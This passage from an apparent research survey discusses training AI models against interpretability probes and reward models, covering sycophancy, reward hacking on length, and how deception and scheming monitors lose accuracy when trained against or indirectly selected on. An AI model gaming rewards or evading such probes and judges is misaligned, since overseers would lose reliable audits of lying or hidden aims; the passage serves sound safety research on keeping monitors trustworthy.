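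Filtering also works badly when no single example shows the problem. In another Goodfire paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) added traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence to 5% of a model's training data. For broad traits, removing the tokens that expressed the trait was less reliable than subtracting a concept score from the reward. Fel and colleagues studied preference data that made a model more sycophantic, even though a language model judged under 1% of the examples sycophantic. Using a sycophancy probe to remove 30,000 pairs hardly helped. Penalising the model for relying on the sycophancy direction worked much better.

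### Reward models that try to separate content from style

A developer can try to remove irrelevant features from the reward model instead of adding a probe to the reward. For example, human raters often prefer longer answers, so a reward model may learn to reward length.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a reward model that splits an activation into a causal part $z^c$ and a non-causal part $z^{nc}$. The reward depends only on $z^c$. Like ReDAct, CausalRM has a reconstruction loss and an adversarial classifier, which here discourages $z^{nc}$ from carrying information about human preferences.

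The theory assumes that the causes of preferences can be separated from irrelevant features, and that a good reward is independent of those features. The training losses don't guarantee this. If longer answers tend to win in the training data, length helps predict preferences, so the adversarial loss pushes it out of $z^{nc}$. The reconstruction loss favours encoding length somewhere, and the only other place is $z^c$, which determines the reward. A penalty on the amount of information in $z^c$ discourages this, but it doesn't distinguish causes of preference from useful correlates. CausalRM did reduce sensitivity to length and sycophancy in the paper's experiments, so the method may work better than its losses guarantee.

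*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) aims for counterfactual invariance, which means that changing only an answer's length would not change its reward. Learning this exactly requires pairs of answers that differ only in length, and the paper notes that it is hard to turn a response of length 100 into an equivalent one of length 50. The paper therefore enforces a weaker condition, that the reward be statistically independent of length.

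That condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose quality $q$ and length $l$ are independent coin flips with values 1 and −1, and the reward is $r=ql$. The reward is independent of length because it is equally likely to be 1 or −1 for long and short answers. But changing only an answer's length flips the sign of its reward. Requiring independence can also remove too much. If longer answers are more helpful on average, a reward that is independent of length has to ignore some of that helpfulness.

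A separate reward model with fixed weights avoids the problem of a changing mixing function. But if the policy learns to write unusual answers, the reward model has to separate quality from style in combinations that its training data may not have included.

### Should probes stay out of training?

Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, thinks the strongest objection to training on probes is that it would spoil interpretability as a test set. On this view, developers should use probes only to audit a model, for instance for lying or scheming, because training on them might not work well and could make those audits unreliable. Libon and colleagues associate the view that developers should never train on probes with Zvi Mowshowitz's 2025 essay *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

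Nanda nonetheless defends research on this. The experiments above suggest that the damage depends heavily on the method. The forum post *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* accepts that optimising against a probe also optimises against interpretability, but argues that some techniques may fix many problems with negligible harm to interpretability. Fel and colleagues consider the risk manageable because a new probe usually recovered what the old one had lost, but they say it is unknown whether this holds for frontier models.

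The case for retraining probes is strongest for harmful answers, because people can read and label new answers to train a replacement probe. It is much weaker for deception and hidden aims, where reliable labels are scarce, as Smith and colleagues describe. Without labels, a developer can neither train a new probe nor measure whether the old one still works. That is a good reason to keep at least some deception probes out of training, since a broken one may be impossible to replace.

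Keeping a monitor out of training doesn't guarantee that it will keep working. Ordinary training can weaken a probe, as Llorente-Saguer found with Gemma-3. Training against one monitor can also weaken others. When Wong and colleagues penalised answers that a language-model judge flagged, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34%. Using a probe at a different layer may not help. After Fel and colleagues trained through a probe at layer 19, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards.

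A held-back probe can also become part of training indirectly, if developers keep adjusting the training until the model passes. Suppose a bad model has a 10% chance of passing, and each adjustment gives it a new, independent chance without improving it. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one version passes is about 65%.
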